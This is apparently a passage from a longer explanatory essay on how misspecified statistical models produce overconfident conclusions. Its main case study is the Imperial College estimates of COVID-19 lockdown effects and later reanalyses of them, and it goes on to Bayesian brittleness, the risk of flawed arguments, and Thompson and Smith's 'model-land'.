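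Biologists meet this problem when they use DNA to work out how species are related. Each position in a DNA sequence is rather like a toss, and each candidate tree comes with a simplified model of how DNA changes. The method often gives one tree a probability of 100%, even when that tree is clearly wrong. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* (2008) describes how confidence can grow faster than accuracy when there is a very large amount of data. It also mentions that new priors on the lengths of a tree's branches, tried as a remedy, improved the results. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, traced the problem to the way the method compares models. When the models are nearly equally wrong, the calculation supports one with high confidence and rejects the others.

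### Lockdowns in eleven countries

In March 2020, European governments closed schools, banned public events and ordered people to stay at home, often within a few weeks. A team at Imperial College London estimated how much each measure had cut COVID-19 transmission in 11 countries, and published the results in *Nature*. *The coronavirus response* quotes the two findings that attracted the most attention, that lockdown had cut transmission by 81% (range 75% to 87%) and that the measures as a whole had averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million).

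The model works backwards from daily deaths. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, set out the equations in an April version that covers 14 countries. The expected number of deaths on a given day is

deaths = fatality rate × sum over earlier days of (infections × chance of dying after that delay).

The delay averages 23 days. New infections depend on earlier ones:

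infections = share of people still susceptible × R × weighted sum of earlier infections.

Here R is the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. Each country starts at its own value, R₀, and each measure then lowers R by a fixed proportion:

R = R₀ × exp(−sum of the effects of the measures in force).

The model assumes that each measure has the same effect in every country, with one exception. In the April version, the effect of lockdown could vary between countries. In the *Nature* paper, the effect that could vary was that of the last measure each country introduced, which was lockdown everywhere except Sweden.

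In this equation, R changes only when a government introduces or lifts a measure, an assumption that Flaxman and colleagues state openly. If people had already begun to avoid crowds on their own, the resulting fall in transmission would appear as the effect of a measure. The assumption also affects the estimate of deaths averted, because R stays at R₀ in the model when there are no measures, as if nobody would have changed their behaviour as the hospitals filled.

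Deaths are also a blurred record of infections. Flaxman and colleagues used a distribution of times from infection to death with a standard deviation of about 9 days. A sudden drop in infections therefore shows up as a slow decline in deaths over several weeks, and two measures introduced a week apart affect the death curve in nearly the same way. As with the non-identified a and b, we can learn much more from the deaths about the total effect of the measures than about how to divide it between them.

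The prior also influences how the total reduction in R is divided among the measures. The April version has six effects, one for each of five measures and one for the start of government action of any kind. Flaxman and colleagues gave each effect a 48% chance of being slightly harmful, and made every size of total reduction in R about equally probable. They describe this as a belief that a measure could equally raise or lower R. But the same prior gives about an 80% probability that one of the six effects accounts for more than half of their total. One effect was therefore likely to dominate before anyone looked at the deaths, although the prior did not favour lockdown over the rest.

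### What happened when critics changed the model

Kristian Soltesz and colleagues ran Imperial's original code with small changes. In *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*, from LTH, the Swedish engineering faculty where he works, Soltesz explains that the measures came too close together for their effects to be separated using data on deaths. The problem is visible in the results for Sweden because it had no lockdown. With the published settings, the model estimated that a ban on public events cut transmission by 71% in Sweden and by less than 2% in each of the other ten countries.

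Which measure came last in Sweden depends on how the measures are defined. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and successive versions of the model used different dates for the ban. Whether Sweden closed its schools is also debatable, since older students moved online while younger children stayed in class. Soltesz's group tried several reasonable choices, and each time the model assigned the large effect to whichever measure came last.

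In *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (2021), Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues instead changed the form of the model. The Imperial team had built another model for the United States, in which R depends on people's movement, as recorded by Google, and can also drift from week to week. Chin and colleagues applied this mobility model to Europe in a 2020 draft, *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*. The table compares the mobility model with the original for six of the countries, using data up to 5 May.

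| Country | Original model, R the day before lockdown | Original model, R at lockdown | Mobility model, R at lockdown (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.42 | 0.40 | 0.50 (0.27 to 0.79) |
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 (0.28 to 1.05) |
| United Kingdom | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 (0.75 to 1.60) |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 (0.86 to 1.76) |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 (1.22 to 2.42) |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 (3.47 to 6.45) |

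Both models look about equally close to the daily deaths. In the original model, lockdown cut R by an average of 80% overnight. In the mobility model, R was already below 1 in four of the ten countries that locked down, and between 1 and 1.3 in three more. People in most of these countries had started moving around less before lockdown.

Chin and colleagues also tried a model with mobility and all the measures together. Up to 5 May, only mobility and the ban on public events had effects whose 95% ranges excluded zero. They concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown were "grossly exaggerated", but did not claim that lockdowns had no effect.

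Chin and colleagues' results are better evidence that lockdown's effect is uncertain than that it is small. Even in the mobility model, R was clearly above 1 at lockdown in Belgium, France and Spain. In the combined model, the 95% range for lockdown's effect included both no effect and a cut in R of about 97%, and with data up to 12 July it no longer included zero. Lockdowns also work largely by keeping people at home, so a model that already includes mobility may attribute little of the fall in R to lockdown, even where lockdown caused the change in mobility. Chin and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from the combined model.

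They preferred the mobility model because it scored better on three standard measures of fit, which penalise flexible models. As with the two coins, a better score shows that a model predicts the data better than the others compared, but not that it has the causes right.

The original model itself produced a result more damaging to the published estimate. When Chin and colleagues added the three other countries with suitable data, the model's estimate of the average cut in R at lockdown fell from 80% to 73%. When they also extended the period to 12 July, it fell to 64%. Both figures are below the published range of 75% to 87%, which reflected uncertainty within the model but not the effect of the choice of countries or dates.

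By contrast, *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* used reported cases and found that R was significantly above 1 before lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries. But this method smooths its estimates over time, so in countries where the estimate fell below 1 soon after lockdown, such as Austria and Switzerland, R could already have been below 1 beforehand.

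One of the weaker criticisms of the Imperial model came from Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), who objected in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* that R must fall in any epidemic as susceptible people run out, and that the model contradicts this. But the equation for infections in the April version has a separate factor for the susceptible share of the population. If 5% of a country had caught the virus, this factor would be 0.95, a reduction far too small to explain a fall in R from 3 to below 1.

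Flaxman and colleagues answered Soltesz's group in *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (2020). They had already conceded part of the criticism in their original paper, where they wrote that the measures came too close together for any individual effect except lockdown's to be identifiable. In April, they had defended that exception by arguing that lockdown's effect was the only identifiable one when all countries shared the same effects. Soltesz's group objected that a large estimate does not prove that an effect is identifiable. The Swedish results support them, because an estimated effect that changes when someone redefines a school closure comes at least partly from the model.

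*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) re-examined whether full lockdowns were necessary to reverse waves of infection, and its analysis of deaths put the peak in infections earlier than expected. Some statisticians who discussed the paper replied that daily deaths alone could not support such a conclusion, which should be checked against data on mobility, antibodies and the use of health services. Others asked whether the method's smooth curves might hide sudden changes. A smooth curve has to start falling before a sudden drop, which makes infections seem to peak early. The Imperial model has the opposite bias, because it does not let R fall until a government acts.

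The decline in deaths shows that R fell below 1 that spring, whichever model we use. Soltesz's group accepts that the measures helped to slow the virus. But estimates of how much lockdown, the earlier measures and voluntary caution each contributed to the fall in R depend on the model.

### How small a change can reverse an answer

Soltesz's group and Chin's group changed the model in ways that other researchers might reasonably have chosen. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, asked how small a change can be and still overturn a conclusion. One of their measures of a change's size is the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event. They proved that for most models of a continuous quantity, an arbitrarily small change to the model can produce almost any answer that the original allowed before the data were taken into account, provided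 the measurements are precise enough. This holds for any number of observations.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. We want to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, using a single observation at 0.5. In the original model, the mean and a parameter θ rise together from near 0 to near 1, and a flat prior on θ gives an estimate of one half. Now we cut a very narrow gap in the model around 0.5, where the probability is a billion times lower unless θ is at least 0.999. The gap is so narrow that no event's probability changes by more than a tiny amount. But the observation fell inside it, so the posterior puts nearly all its weight on values of θ above 0.999, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. A similar gap could move the estimate to nearly 0.

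The natural reply is that nobody would propose such a model, because the gap sits exactly where the observation fell and an analyst could place it there only after seeing the data. On this view, the theorem's definition of a tiny change allows unreasonable models, since two models can count as close even when one gives the actual observation a billion times the probability that the other does.

Owhadi and colleagues agree that such models can look perverse, but think that they reveal a real instability. In another example, the priors under consideration give an event a probability of at most 50% before the data. Owhadi and colleagues exclude extreme gaps by requiring every model to agree with a reference model about the probability of each observation, to within a factor γ. After n observations, the highest possible posterior estimate is

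1 ÷ (1 + γ^(−2n)).

If γ is 1.01, each model can differ from the reference by only about 1% per observation. The highest estimate is then 52% after 5 observations, 88% after 100 and above 99.99% after 500, because small errors multiply, as they did with the two coins. Errors of this size have little effect with five observations, but five observations are also too few to detect much larger errors.

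This is a worst case, because every error has to favour the same conclusion. The theorem shows that no general guarantee protects a Bayesian answer from small mistakes in the model, but it doesn't show that ordinary mistakes do this much damage. Problems with a limited number of outcomes are much safer. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, one that always lands heads and 101 that are fair. If a coin picked at random lands heads ten times in a row, there is a 91% probability that it is the unfair one, and this hardly changes if the bag holds 100 coins or the fair ones are slightly unbalanced. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that people with limited information may do better with coarse models than with elaborate ones.

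### The chance that an argument is flawed

Even if an analysis passes every available check, its theory, its model or its arithmetic may still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed including this possibility in the result. Let X be the event of interest. Then

P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

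Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). There is a one in a thousand chance (10⁻³) that the argument is flawed, and in that case the risk would be one in a hundred (10⁻²). The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The total risk is about 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the argument's own figure of 10⁻⁹, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A more detailed calculation that lowered the argument's figure to 10⁻¹² would barely change the total. Checking the argument for mistakes, or finding another argument that doesn't share them, could do more to lower it. If two arguments each have an independent 10⁻³ chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 10⁻⁶, and the total risk falls to about 10⁻⁸. If a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other 10% likely, perhaps because both rest on the same theory, the total falls only to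 about 10⁻⁶.

The formula needs the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is, and both are hard to estimate. By the rule of three, people would have to examine about 3,000 similar arguments and find no flaws before they could put the first number below one in a thousand. The second number may be very low, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If it were 10⁻⁶ in the example, the total risk would be 2 × 10⁻⁹. But without a sound argument, the analyst has to estimate it from a prior and may have little or no data.

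Someone could misuse the formula to make any unlikely disaster look worrying by choosing a high value for the second number. But the formula corrects the common mistake of reporting a probability that assumes an argument is sound as if it were the probability of the event. It is worth using on any very small probability, because such a figure can hardly be more reliable than the argument behind it.

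### Two ways out of model-land

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes model-land as a hypothetical world in which researchers judge simulations against other simulations and know all their models' imperfections. People are still in model-land when they run a simulation many times, count how often something happens, and report that frequency as its probability in the real world. Thompson and Smith argue that people who make this mistake implicitly judge the model's structure to be perfect.

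Some researchers use the term "Big Surprise" for an important event that a model cannot produce. For example, many central banks used economic models with no financial sector, in which a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 may have been impossible. Such an event shows that all the earlier probabilities depended on a false assumption, so updating within the model is not enough.

In some systems, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows into a large one later, which is called the "butterfly effect". Forecasters can allow for this by running their model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith describe a "hawkmoth effect", in which a tiny error in the model's equations also grows with time. Measuring the starting conditions better or running the same equations from more starting points doesn't help with this, and it is unclear how anyone could put a prior on all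 possible equations.

The better approach is to test forecasts repeatedly against outcomes the model has not used. Weather forecasters can do this because their systems produce a new forecast every six hours for years. They learn how far ahead a forecast remains useful by comparing it with a simple alternative, the range of temperatures recorded on the same date in past years. A modern weather model can simulate a day one year from now, but its forecast is less informative than those past records. Thompson and Smith worked with a network of humanitarian organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether and how to spend its money. They found that heatwave forecasts for Pakistan were reliable enough several days ahead for the network to act on.

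Epidemic modellers can sometimes run a similar test by fitting a model to most countries and predicting deaths in one they left out. This gives useful evidence of how well the model predicts, but it can't fully settle which measure caused the fall, because models in which different measures caused it may predict the same deaths.

The other approach is for problems where the answer will come too late, or only once. Thompson and Smith call these "climate-like" tasks. One of their examples is whether a nuclear explosion would set fire to the Earth's atmosphere, which scientists did calculate. Experts have to judge how the model relates to the world from its record in simulating the past, and state its known limitations.

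Thompson and Smith's main example comes from the IPCC's 2013 report. Climate models gave a central 90% range for the average global temperature in 2100, but the scientists judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. The formula for flawed arguments would imply about a 26% chance that the models were flawed if a range from flawed models never contained the truth, and about a 39% chance if such a range contained it 30% of the time.

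The outcome in 2100 will be weak evidence of who was right. A temperature inside the range would favour the models' 90% over the experts' two-thirds by a Bayes factor of 1.35, and one outside it would favour the experts by 3.3. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can collect hundreds of such factors in a year.

### When no test is possible

Without new outcomes, researchers can still compare a model with past ones. Thompson and Smith point out that this works better for rejecting a model than for accepting one. A model that fails to reproduce what has already happened is inadequate for that purpose, but one that succeeds may have been adjusted until it did. The original lockdown model and the mobility model both passed this test.

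Researchers can also build models with different structures and see which conclusions hold in all of them. Swapnil Mishra, a member of the Imperial team, later worked on a model that estimated R for local areas of the United Kingdom. For some places, its projections didn't overlap with those of another group. *Reply to Discussion by authors of Mishra et al* argues that such conflicts may be an advantage if people understand how the models differ. For instance, a model that links neighbouring areas predicts that a local outbreak will spread, while one without such links may not. Officials who see both learn that the forecast depends on how strongly the areas are connected, which they may be able to investigate.

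Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because the models may share a mistake. In the two-coin example, the models agree that the coin is biased, and both are wrong. Thompson and Smith question why researchers treat a collection of imperfect models as a probability distribution. The spread between models shows that at least some of them are wrong, but it doesn't limit how far the truth can be from all of them.

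There is a good case for using models even when they may be wrong, because they let other people examine the assumptions behind a decision. Governments had to decide about lockdowns in March 2020 whether or not anyone had a reliable model, and a minister who used no equations would still have relied on assumptions about how people behave and how a virus spreads. Critics with better data should also remember what was available at the time. According to one comment on Wood and colleagues' paper, the paper relied on a summary of the delay from infection to death published in July 2020, four months after the first British lockdown.

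Chung's 2023 review of Thompson's book *Escape from Model Land* takes an example from climate economics, the DICE model, which weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from future warming. Its results depend heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. Chung calls the choice of this rate a moral judgement. Because the model states it as a number, critics can dispute it and calculate what follows from another value. They can't do that when a politician makes the same kind of judgement by feeling that future losses can wait. Thompson warns against trusting models too much, but also against trusting them too little, because discarding them loses valuable information.

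The lockdown estimates support this defence, because they could be tested in a way that an official's intuition could not. The Imperial team published its equations and code, which allowed Soltesz's group to show that the model assigned the large effect to whichever measure came last.

Almost everyone who uses a model's result can be unaware of an assumption that the technical document states explicitly. According to *The coronavirus response*, people had accessed the *Nature* paper 250,000 times by June 2020, and the Belgian state cited it in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. To judge that figure, the court needed to know that the model attributed every voluntary change in behaviour to the government's measures.
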